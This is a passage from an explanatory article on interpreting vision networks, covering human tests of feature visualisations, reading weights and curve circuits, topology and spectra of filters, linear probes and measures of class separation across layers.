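This is a worst-case result. It shows that misleading functions exist and can be simple, but not how often ordinary training produces them, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open problem. They did test a related prediction, that units closer to linear should be easier to interpret. Across 84 GoogLeNet units, people tended to find a unit's responses easier to predict when the gradient changed direction less at the start of optimisation (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the change in angle and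 interpretability). Another measure of linearity showed no relation to interpretability, so the evidence is preliminary.

### Can people predict what a unit will do?

If pictures of trained units are mostly reliable, people who study them should be able to predict the units' responses. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either optimised pictures or photographs from ImageNet.

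Ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 feature maps. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references, 82% with synthetic images, and close to the 50% expected from guessing with no references. If we assume that people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 84% of cases with photographs and 64% with synthetic images. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

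In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 feature maps, photographs again helped both experts and laypeople more than synthetic pictures did. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic picture. In the first experiment, feature maps picked by researchers for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones, so the published examples are probably not much easier than typical ones.

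One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, because participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the method is meant to explain responses to natural images. A more important limit is that the two photographs in each trial came from opposite extremes of the unit's range, which made the task as easy as possible.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether optimised pictures help people separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely occurs alongside it. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit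 more. They were right about 67% of the time with optimised pictures, 66–67% with photographs and other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no references. Optimised pictures therefore helped a little, but they gave no measurable advantage over the other references in identifying causes.

Larger networks haven't made the task easier. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. With photographs as references, people were right around 80% of the time for every network, and they did worse on the newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer than on GoogLeNet. Photographs helped more than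 synthetic pictures in every network where the researchers tested both, including one trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, whose synthetic pictures were unusually helpful.

For most of the networks, a layer's position did not predict how interpretable its units were. But in the two CLIP networks, which had the largest training set, units in later layers were clearly easier to interpret than those in early layers. So people don't generally get better or worse at predicting single units as features progress from edges to objects.

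### Units with several meanings

Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, like the GoogLeNet unit for cats, foxes and cars. One proposed explanation, superposition, is that a layer represents more features than it has units, so several features have to share a unit. A larger network has more units to spread its features over. This gave Zimmermann and colleagues one reason to expect interpretability to improve with size, but they found no such improvement.

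A single optimised picture can easily fail to reveal that a unit responds to two different things. Suppose a unit's activation is the larger of c and 0.9d, where c measures how much an image looks like a cat and d how much it looks like a car. If c is slightly larger than 0.9d in the starting noise, every gradient step raises c but not d, because only the larger term affects the activation. The final picture shows a cat, although a car could activate the unit 90% as strongly. If the unit adds c and d instead, optimisation raises both and may produce a blend that looks like one strange object.

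Computing several pictures with a term that rewards differences between them can reveal the car. But *Feature Visualization* warns that this term can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, or make the pictures differ in unnatural ways. Multifaceted feature visualisation, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced in 2016, instead starts the optimisation from varied photographs that activate the unit. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* credits this method with showing that units in high layers often respond to several kinds of object or view, while *Feature Visualization* describes its success as limited. A diversity term also doesn't close the gap with photographs, since the nine synthetic pictures in Borowski and colleagues' experiments were already computed with one.

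The top nine photographs can miss a second meaning too, so it is better to sample photographs from the whole range of activations, including moderate ones. Zimmermann and colleagues' harder trials show that the most extreme images leave out a lot. These trials kept the most extreme images as references but took the photographs to be judged from less extreme levels, starting at the 99th percentile, where one image in a hundred activates the unit more strongly. For the two networks tested, accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic pictures.

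They argue that the task was still fair, because the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of extreme images. However, images of cats and cars could produce overlapping activations that form a single peak. The drop may therefore come from second meanings as well as from finer differences in response that people can't see.

### More natural pictures and direct interventions

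Newer methods are meant to keep optimised pictures closer to photographs. *VITAL* (2025) matches the statistics of a synthetic image's activations to those of real images. In its user study, people found the results easier to interpret than those of earlier methods, although complex arrangements of parts, such as an ambulance's, still came out wrong. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) evaluated MACO, which keeps the balance of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs. In a prediction test with 174 participants and three networks, both the visualisation method and the network affected how often people chose correctly. The test compared MACO with older optimised pictures and with no pictures, but not with natural examples, so it can't show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

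Some uses of these pictures don't require people to recognise them. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) synthesises images to test whether a model's representations of text and images match, and accepts an image as evidence if an independent model recognises it. People can recognise many of the images too, but not reliably. The paper notes that its constraints on the images may hide matches that take an unexpected form.

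Realism can also make a picture more misleading. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hypothetical unit that detects grass in a network trained on photographs where all the cows stand on grass. A lifelike picture of a cow in a field could pass their similarity check and still wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. To test which it detects, a researcher can measure the unit's activation with only the cow in a photograph covered, then with only the grass covered. Zeiler and Fergus used the same approach with their grey square. The covered photograph is slightly unnatural, but the measurement doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a synthetic picture.

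## What can be read from a layer's weights?

Pictures show how a unit responds to a handful of inputs. The unit's weights, together with those of the layers below it, determine its response to every input, so in principle we could work out from them everything the unit responds to. Weights beyond the first layer are hard to interpret because they apply to other hidden units instead of pixels. If a unit in GoogLeNet's layer 3b has a weight of 0.4 on a unit in layer 3a, we can learn little from that weight until we know what the unit in 3a detects.

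Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare a network's weights to a compiled program whose variables have lost their names. In place of a name, they use each unit's optimised picture. The weights between one input unit and one output unit form a small grid, which they display next to the two pictures. They also combine all the weights at one position and compute a picture for the mixture. For a car detector, this produced windows in the upper positions and wheels below them. The pictures can mislead, but the weights provide some check on them, since a supposed car detector that took its input mainly from fur detectors would be suspicious.

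### Multiplying through the layers

Another way to give late weights a meaning is to trace them back to something we can already read. Suppose a second-layer unit adds up the outputs of the vertical-edge filter at three positions, one above the other. If we ignore the ReLU between the layers, the unit's effect on the pixels is the sum of three shifted copies of the edge filter:

```
weights on          expanded weights
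the edge map        on the pixels
0  1  0             -1  0  1
0  1  0             -2  0  2
0  1  0             -3  0  3
                    -2  0  2
                    -1  0  1
```

The result is a picture of a taller vertical edge. For two fully connected layers, the same calculation is the matrix product W²W¹, where the superscripts are layer numbers. Voss and colleagues call the results expanded weights and compute them by taking gradients through the network while ignoring each nonlinear step or replacing it with the closest linear one.

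Expanded weights can reveal a simple pattern behind a complicated set of connections. One unit in GoogLeNet's layer 3b takes input from several units in 3a that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding its weights by one more layer shows that it responds to an absence of colour in the centre of its receptive field. The method also helps with bottleneck layers, which compress many channels into a few to save computation. Their units often mix unrelated features, so it is easier to multiply through them and look at the wider layer below.

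The calculation leaves out the ReLU, so it can be wrong when the ReLU affects the result. Suppose a unit adds the edge filter's output, after the ReLU, to that of a second filter with the opposite weights. The unit responds with 3 to both dark-to-bright and bright-to-dark edges, but its expanded weights are all zero because the two filters' weights cancel. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in boundary detectors, which respond where fine texture meets coarse texture, in either order. Fine texture on a given side excites such a unit in one case and inhibits it in the other, so it appears to have no effect in the expanded weights. The gradient on a particular image avoids this problem, but it describes the unit's behaviour only near that image.

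### The wiring of the curve detectors

*Visualizing Weights* is part of the Circuits project, which used these methods to work out how GoogLeNet detects curves. *Zoom In*, the project's introduction, defines a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. The curve circuit ends in a small family of units in layer 3b, each of which responds to curves in a particular orientation. According to *Curve Detectors*, these units respond to curves with a wide range of radii and are largely unaffected by colour, brightness and texture. They also respond weakly to straight edges and angles.

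*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traces how the network builds its curve detectors. Gabor filters near the input feed units that respond to rough lines. These feed detectors for lines and small early curves, which the curve detectors then combine. At each step, a unit has positive weights on smaller pieces that lie along the shape it detects and match the shape's direction at that point. For an arch, these would be a nearly horizontal piece at the top and steeper pieces at the sides. Detectors for curves at other angles use the same wiring, rotated, so a short description covers many units. Curve detectors also respond weakly to straight edges, because an edge supplies some of the pieces that a curve needs.

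To test this account, one of the researchers set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, without copying them from GoogLeNet. The network had about 50,000 parameters, and its units responded to synthetic curves of many radii and angles much as GoogLeNet's did. This is stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, because a mistake about an essential step would probably have shown up in the responses. However, the artificial detectors were less robust to colours and textures, so the hand-written weights captured the main algorithm but not everything the trained weights do.

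The list of curve detectors was also incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found more curve detectors, which filled gaps between the known angles. Each was a direction across several units, so reading the weights of one unit at a time could not have revealed it. The autoencoders also split some units that responded to several things into simpler features.

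Units in a family can share a structure that is simpler than it appears from their individual weights. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes one such unit, in which most of the incoming weights fall into two groups that excite it on opposite sides. Voss and colleagues analysed six of these detectors using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of numbers as a sum of a few non-negative patterns. Two patterns, one for fine texture and one for coarse, explained much of the detectors' connections.

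All these analyses concentrate on the largest weights and leave out the many small ones. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much the small weights matter. It is even harder to tell which weights matter when one unit represents several things. If a unit represents both cats and cars, a connection that the next layer uses to recognise an animal from a cat will also link cars to animals. A very preliminary note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series by interpretability researchers at the AI company Anthropic, calls links like the one from cars to animals "interference weights". They appear in the weight matrix but don't correspond to anything the network needs to compute.

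### A circle among the 3×3 filters

We can also look for patterns across all the filters in a layer, without interpreting individual units. A 3×3 filter has nine weights, so it is a point in nine-dimensional space. In *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018) subtracted each filter's mean and scaled all filters to the same length, so that the filters differed only in the relative pattern of their weights. In later layers, they treated each of a filter's 3×3 grids as a separate point.

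If a layer learns edges at every angle, its filters form a circle in this space:

F(θ) = cos θ · V + sin θ · H

Here V is the vertical-edge filter and H is the same filter rotated by 90 degrees. As θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees, the edge makes one full turn.

The researchers used persistent homology to detect such a circle without looking specifically for edges. The method places a small ball around every point and grows all the balls at the same rate. Balls on a ring first join into a closed loop, then grow large enough to fill the hole. The loop's lifetime is the difference between the ball sizes at which the loop forms and fills in. Random points produce many short-lived loops, whereas a clear ring produces one long-lived loop.

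Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson pooled the first-layer filters of 100 networks trained on MNIST and kept the 30% in the most crowded regions. These 1,920 filters formed a circle of edges, but the second layer showed only a weak circle. In a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet, the circle was the dominant pattern in convolutional layers 2 to 12 of 13. The first layer had too few grids of weights to test. Late layers therefore also use edge-shaped weights. For example, an edge-shaped grid applied to a map of where fur appears responds where the fur begins or ends.

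On colour images from CIFAR-10, the circle appeared in the first layer after about 300 training steps, broke apart at 500 and returned at 1,500 with additional structure. It appeared in the second layer at 1,000 steps. The layer closer to the input therefore formed the circle first, but it was still reorganising after the circle had appeared in the second layer. This shows that a layer's filters can have a recognisable pattern before the layer has converged.

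The circle also seemed to help networks generalize. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson fixed the first layer of an MNIST network to an ideal circle of edges and tested it on photographs of house numbers. It reached 28% accuracy, compared with 11% for a normally trained network and 12% for one with a fixed random first layer. All three kinds of network reached about 99% on MNIST itself. The improvement is clear, but 28% is still poor, and the comparison averages only three training runs of each kind.

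When the researchers identified a circle, they relied partly on visual judgement, both of the graphs and of how far one loop's lifetime exceeded the others. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo, Rucco and Paluzo-Hidalgo (2026), in *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions*, replaced this judgement with a calculation. They divide each loop's lifetime l_i by the total to get a share p_i, and then compute

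PE = −Σ p_i log p_i

A single loop gives an entropy of 0, two equally long-lived loops give 0.69, and 32 give 3.47. Entropy therefore falls as the total lifetime becomes concentrated in fewer loops. The researchers call a layer condensed when the longest-lived loops account for nearly all the total lifetime, and dispersed when many loops each account for a noticeable share. They trained 100 networks on MNIST and 60 on CIFAR-10 and applied this test every 100 steps.

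| Dataset and layer | Dispersed (steps) | Condensed (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, layer 1 | Up to 100 | After 500 |
| MNIST, layer 2 | After about 3,000, with gaps | Before 500 |
| CIFAR-10, layer 1 | Before 500 | From about 11,100 |
| CIFAR-10, layer 2 | Before 400 | About 1,200 to 5,700 |

On MNIST, the first layer condensed while accuracy was still rising quickly. A second dominant loop appeared from step 6,000, when accuracy had already reached 99%, so the filters reorganised with almost no visible effect on accuracy. The second layer instead went from a few loops to many. On CIFAR-10, accuracy levelled off near 77% at around step 10,000, shortly before the first layer met the test. By then, the second layer had already condensed and lost its clear structure again. These results don't support a simple rule that the first layer organises before the second.

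The first layer condensed after about one pass through the training data on MNIST and 28 passes on CIFAR-10. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues say that the timing depends on the dataset, but they also used different architectures and optimisers (Adam for MNIST and stochastic gradient descent for CIFAR-10), so the data may not explain the gap. The exact timing also depends on their analysis, because they discarded short-lived loops and chose thresholds that separated the two states well in the same runs. The late condensation on CIFAR-10 doesn't contradict the circle that Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson saw at 300 steps, because a circle can be visible long before it dominates.

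### Signs and averages in each layer

Engineers usually monitor much simpler statistics. The experts who helped design *DeepTracker* considered individual weights generally meaningless but wanted to see sums, variances and rates of change for each filter and layer. They expected each layer's weights to start in a bell-shaped distribution and become more varied. By another rule of thumb, each update should be about a thousandth as large as the weights it changes. In the first training step on the edge filter, the update had length 0.087 and the filter 2.45, a ratio of 0.035. By this rule, the learning rate of 0.1 was about 35 times too high. These checks can reveal a faulty training run, but not which features a layer has learned.

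The sum of a filter's weights is more informative. Gamba, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperplane Arrangements of Trained ConvNets Are Biased*, divided this sum by the length of the filter and counted how many filters in each layer had a negative value. About half did at the start of training, because the weights were random. As AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the share of negative values rose quickly toward 100% in every layer except the first.

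After the first layer, all inputs have passed through a ReLU and can't be negative. If a filter's weights have a negative sum and its bias is zero, it stays off when all its inputs are equally active, and switches on only for particular patterns. The edge filter acquired this property in its second training step, when it stopped responding to the flat patch. In the first layer, the share of filters with a negative sum stayed near half, which Gamba and colleagues link to the pairs of opposite edge filters there. Such pairs are less useful in late layers, where a filter may detect something like a face.

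VGG19, a network with 16 convolutional layers, behaved differently depending on the data:

- On CIFAR-10, layers 2 to 8 developed a strong shared sign. Apart from layer 1, these were also the layers that the researchers could not reset to their starting weights without a large loss of accuracy.
- On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, layers 9 and 10 also developed a strong shared sign and became necessary.
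- On ImageNet, almost all layers first became mostly negative. Layers 2, 6 and 7 later switched to mostly positive, with the change taking place between epochs 30 and 50, while the training loss was on a plateau.

When VGG19 started from unsuitable weights and failed to learn ImageNet, the share stayed at 50%, even though gradient steps changed the later layers' weights. When all the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the bias appeared only once the training loss began to fall. A shared sign therefore indicates that a layer has begun to fit something, but not that it has learned anything useful about the images. The switch on ImageNet also shows that a sign that looks strong and stable early in training can still change.

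Some patterns in the weights come from the architecture. *Weight Banding* reports horizontal stripes in the last convolutional layer of common networks that pool their feature maps before the fully connected layers. Averaging a map over all positions discards information about location, so the stripes may let the filters use vertical position before it is lost.

### What singular values show and hide

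A learned pattern can be too small to see in individual weights and still stand out in the matrix as a whole. For example, in a 1000×1000 matrix of random weights with mean 0 and variance 1/1000, a typical weight is about 0.03 in size and the largest singular value is close to 2. Adding a learned rank-one pattern with singular value 3, spread over the whole matrix, changes each weight by only about 0.003, a tenth of the random variation. But it raises the largest singular value to about 3.33, well above the others.

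For a learned piece of strength θ, random matrix theory gives the largest singular value of such a matrix as

s = θ + 1/θ, if θ > 1

If the learned piece's strength θ is 1 or less, the largest singular value stays near 2 and the piece is hidden in the noise. Above 1, SVD recovers the learned direction only approximately. The squared cosine of the angle between the recovered and learned directions is 1 − 1/θ², if the learned directions are unrelated to the random weights.

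| Strength of the learned piece | Largest singular value | Cosine with the learned direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | About 0 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | About 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.75 |
| 3.0 | 3.33 | 0.94 |

A layer can have learned something even if its spectrum has no outliers. If researchers have kept the starting checkpoint, they can subtract it from the trained weights and apply SVD to the difference. The subtraction removes the random starting weights, so even a weak learned component is visible.

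Davis Brown describes how he and his colleagues used singular directions to interpret convolutional networks. They applied SVD to a layer's weights, measured its activations along each singular direction, and studied each direction as if it were a neuron, using optimised pictures and example images. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracked singular values and vectors during training and reports that the top singular vectors stabilise earlier. Parts of a layer can therefore settle at different times, and a single convergence time for the whole layer would hide this.

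In many large trained networks, the spectrum has no clear gap between noise and a few learned outliers. The large values thin out gradually. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, describe this tail with a power law. They take the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values, and fit their density as

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, doubling λ halves the number of eigenvalues above it, and if α is 4, doubling it cuts that number to an eighth. Martin and Mahoney interpret heavy tails as a sign of strong correlations that the weights acquired in training. With Peng, they later reported that averages based on α, computed without training or test data, correlated with the published accuracy of many pretrained models, particularly within a family of architectures.

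Researchers dispute whether the tails follow a power law at all. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, found that most singular values and vectors of trained networks looked random, and that only the largest seemed to carry learned information. They concluded that a single exponent could not generally describe the distribution of those large values. When Martin and Mahoney themselves analysed models from a contest on predicting accuracy, they found that the exponent worked well among networks of the same depth but could perform poorly when they combined networks of different depths. The exponent may help to compare similar models, but it doesn't identify the features in a layer.

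### Comparing weights with the network's sensitivity

The Neural Feature Ansatz, which links WᵀW to the input directions that most affect the output, says more about the content of the weights. For a network with a single output f, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) compute the gradient g_i of f with respect to the layer's input on each training example i. The ansatz states that

WᵀW ∝ (average of g_i g_iᵀ)^s

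where s is a positive power. Suppose a layer has two inputs, and the output depends only on the first. Every gradient then has the form (a, 0), and the averaged matrix has a single nonzero entry, in the upper left corner. The ansatz predicts that the layer's weights on the second input are zero. If the output depends on the sum of the inputs, all four entries are equal, and the layer should amplify the sum and ignore the difference.

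We can derive the relation for a linear network with one hidden layer. If f(x) = aᵀWx, the gradient is Wᵀa for every input, so the averaged matrix is WᵀaaᵀW. Gradient descent with very small steps preserves the equality aaᵀ = WWᵀ if it holds at the start. Replacing aaᵀ with WWᵀ turns the averaged matrix into (WᵀW)², so the ansatz holds exactly with s = 1/2. Tansley and colleagues extended this result to L linear layers, where the power for the first layer is 1/L.

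For nonlinear networks, the evidence is mainly empirical. Radhakrishnan and colleagues computed both sides of the relation in trained networks and found them highly correlated. They also tested the idea on a kernel machine, a standard method that has no layers and predicts from similarities between examples. They fitted the machine, computed its averaged gradient matrix, used that matrix to reweight the inputs, and repeated these steps. This procedure learned features similar to those of neural networks and predicted well on tabular data, which suggests that the averaged gradients capture something useful about the task.

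The relation can still fail, as the nonlinear counterexamples of Tansley and colleagues show. At the start of training, a wide layer's random weights amplify all input directions roughly equally, whatever the gradients are. In a trained network, two neurons can respond strongly to the same irrelevant input and cancel in the next layer, so the weights on that input are large even though the output doesn't depend on it. Weight decay tends to remove these unneeded weights. Even where the relation holds, the gradients depend on the trained weights, so we can't use the formula to calculate the weights before training. The relation also describes only which inputs a layer amplifies, because WᵀW contains no information about the output directions.

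### Splitting the weights into parts

SVD separates a layer's computations poorly when they overlap. Suppose a layer has two mechanisms of strength 1 that write to perpendicular outputs, one reading the direction (1, 0) and the other reading (0.6, 0.8). SVD requires perpendicular input directions, so it returns the sum and difference of these two, with strengths of about 1.26 and 0.63, instead of the directions the mechanisms read.

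Parameter decomposition, introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), drops this requirement. It splits a network's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, and the network needs only a few of them for any given input. In the example, removing the second component should not change the output for an input that concerns only the first mechanism. The method recovered known mechanisms in toy models, but it needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced these problems. It splits each matrix into pieces that each have one input and one output direction, learns which pieces matter for each input, and randomly weakens the others during training to check that the output stays the same.

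Goodfire, an interpretability company, has since developed an adversarial version of parameter decomposition and applied it to full language models. The same method works for both attention and feed-forward layers, whereas methods that split activations have had difficulty covering both. Earlier work had used parameter decomposition to find induction heads in a small transformer trained on a toy task. These attention heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict that the token that followed it will follow again. Results on full language models are harder to check than results on toy models, whose mechanisms researchers already know. A split that preserves a language model's output could still divide its computation arbitrarily.

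Another option is to train a network whose weights are easier to read. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything unnecessary for a simple task, such as closing a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit that remained for this task, one neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double ones. A later attention step found the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the string. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

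Sparse weights made the models less capable for their size and much less efficient to train. Larger models improved the balance between capability and readability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Voss and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that sparse networks might solve the problem of the many small weights, but called it speculative to draw conclusions about ordinary networks from them. Gao and colleagues trained connections between sparse and ordinary models to address this limitation, but their results are preliminary.

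## What does each successive layer add?

A layer's weights show what it computes from the layer below, but not how much closer the result brings the network to a correct answer. Researchers measure activations to find that out. Because a layer receives only the output of the layer below, it can keep or lose information about the image but can't add any. However, it can make the information easier to use.

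Suppose a number x is −2 or 2 for pictures of cats and 0 for pictures of dogs. No single cut-off on x separates cats from dogs. A layer with two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), outputs (0, 2) or (2, 0) for cats and (0, 0) for dogs. The two activations add up to 2 for cats and 0 for dogs, so a cut-off at 1 on their sum separates them.

### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed a way to measure this progress at any layer. They freeze the network, run labelled images through it, and train a simple classifier on the activations h_k of layer k:

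p = softmax(W h_k + b)

W and b are new weights and biases, and softmax turns the resulting scores into a probability for each class. Training the probe changes only W and b, so it doesn't affect the network. It also can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, because a linear classifier of this kind has none. The probe's error on new images measures how well a linear classifier can separate the classes using that layer's activations.

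Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a network made of 16 blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. On ImageNet, where guessing among the 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time, the probes' error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, from 76% to 77% at the eighth block. To keep the probes small, they averaged each channel over all positions, which left 256 numbers per image in the first blocks and 2,048 in the last. Some of the improvement may come from giving the later probes more numbers. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all had 1,024 channels, so depth clearly helped too.

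The training loss rewards linear separation only at the last layer, so the steady progress in the middle layers is a by-product. This progress doesn't seem to require labels. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* trained convolutional networks with a local learning rule, in which each layer adjusts its own weights. Probe accuracy again rose with depth and then levelled off. When the researchers disabled any component of the rule, accuracy no longer rose this way, so stacking layers is not enough to produce the rise.

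A probe can do well on a layer that hasn't learned anything. In a small MNIST network with random, untrained weights, the probe's error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers, mostly because of the first ReLU. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) derives widths at which two random ReLU layers make non-overlapping classes linearly separable with high probability. Researchers who want to know what training contributed therefore need to probe the untrained network too.

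A probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe can read. W and b are the probe's parameters, and the network's next layer may give the same directions no weight. Researchers can test whether the network uses the information by removing it and checking whether the output changes, as Bau and colleagues did when they switched off the units for ski resorts. A poor probe result doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

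Probes can reveal problems that don't show up in the loss. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network for MNIST that was too deep to train normally, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers.

### Which labels does one filter favour?

A probe measures a whole layer. Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2023), in *The mechanism underlying successful deep learning*, extended the method to single filters, using a VGG-16 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10:

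1. Cut the network after layer m, keep the weights below the cut fixed, and train a new output layer on the activations of layer m. This is a linear probe.
2. In the new output layer, set all weights to zero except those that come from one filter.
3. Run the test images through the network and record the average score that this filter gives each of the ten labels, separately for images of each class.
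4. Divide the resulting 10×10 table by its largest entry and mark every entry above 0.3.

If the filter responds to images of cats, dogs and deer by raising the scores of all three labels, all nine entries that combine those labels are marked. Tzach and colleagues call such a group a cluster. Marked entries outside any cluster count as noise.

A single filter in the last convolutional layer can't classify images well on its own, because it gives almost every image the same label. But a strong response suggests that the image belongs to one of the roughly three classes in the filter's cluster, and another filter with a different cluster can narrow the choice further. Each label is in the clusters of about 150 of the layer's 512 filters. For a picture of a cat, these 150 filters all support "cat". Each also supports about two other labels, so each of the nine wrong labels gets support from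 about 2 × 150 / 9, or 33, filters. Many of the remaining filters count against the wrong labels, so Tzach and colleagues estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio is above 5.

This also explains why the layer has more filters than it needs. Ten labels form only 120 different groups of three, but the layer has 512 filters, and randomly removing about 150 of them left accuracy at 94%.

Meir, Tzach and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning*, repeated the analysis on CIFAR-100 and gave a formula for the ratio between the signal and the noise outside clusters:

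SNR = C · K · N / n

C is the average number of labels in a cluster, K the number of clusters per filter, N the number of labels in the dataset and n the number of noise entries per filter. The last column below shows the result of applying this formula to their measurements. The formula leaves out confusion between labels in the same cluster, which is small when there are 100 labels.

| VGG-16 layer | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 noise entries (of 100) | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 SNR |
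|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.5% | 19.6 | 35.2% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 85.2% | 18.3 | 43.9% | 2.6 |
| 7 | 93.1% | 6.4 | 57.7% | 6.4 |
| 10 | 94.0% | 3.8 | 75.2% | 31.9 |
| 13 | 94.0% | 1.5 | 74.5% | 4.7 |

Accuracy and the signal-to-noise ratio improve together up to layer 10, but not beyond it. On CIFAR-10, the last three layers more than halve the noise without improving accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the ratio falls from 32 to 5 and accuracy barely changes. Meir and colleagues consider layers 11 to 13 redundant for such small images, because the filters cover the whole feature map by layer 10. All the layers in the table end in pooling. The noise doesn't fall steadily between them, and Tzach and colleagues found that it usually rose sharply in the layer right after pooling.

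The ratio doesn't explain differences between networks well either. EfficientNet-B0, a more recent convolutional network, reached 86.7% on CIFAR-100 although its final ratio, by the same formula, was only about 11. Both papers are titled as accounts of the mechanism behind successful deep learning, but averages over many images can't establish that mechanism. The method also uses the weights of a newly trained output layer to describe a filter, and the original network doesn't have that layer.

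The depth at which accuracy rises depends on the task and the network. VGG-16 reached most of its final accuracy on CIFAR-10 by layer 2. When Meir and colleagues probed EfficientNet-B0 on ImageNet, accuracy was 2% after stage 1, 19% after stage 5, 49% after stage 7 and 75% after stage 9. On CIFAR-100, the same architecture gained almost nothing between stages 4 and 5.

### A law of data separation

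A classifier's accuracy ignores how far the classes are from the boundary between them. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, use a finer measure, which they call separation fuzziness:

D = Tr(SS_w · SS_b⁺)

SS_w measures how much activations vary around the mean of their own class, and SS_b measures how much the class means vary around the overall mean. The sign ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which replaces division when SS_b is a matrix, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the result. If a layer has only one unit, D is the within-class spread divided by the between-class spread.

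Here are activations of one unit in each of three successive layers, for two pictures of cats and two of dogs:

| Layer | Cats | Dogs | Within | Between | D | Correct with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 4 | 4, 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 5, 7 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 of 4 |
| 3 | 1.5, 2.5 | 5.5, 6.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.0625 | 4 of 4 |

In layer 1, the cats are each 2 away from their mean of 2 and the dogs are each 2 away from their mean of 6, so the squared distance within each class is 4. The two class means are each 2 away from the overall mean of 4, so that squared distance is also 4. Each further layer divides D by four, even though the classifier is already perfect in layer 2.

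He and Su found that D falls by a roughly constant factor in trained networks too:

D_l ≈ ρ^l · D_0

The fuzziness after l layers is approximately D_l = ρ^l D_0, where D_0 is the fuzziness of the raw images and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. In a 20-layer fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, ρ was 0.818. At that rate, if D starts at 10, the first three layers reduce it to 8.2, 6.7 and 5.5, and it halves about every three and a half layers. In fully connected networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers, trained with three different optimisers, the logarithm of D fell in an almost straight line from layer to layer, with correlations between −0.997 and −1.

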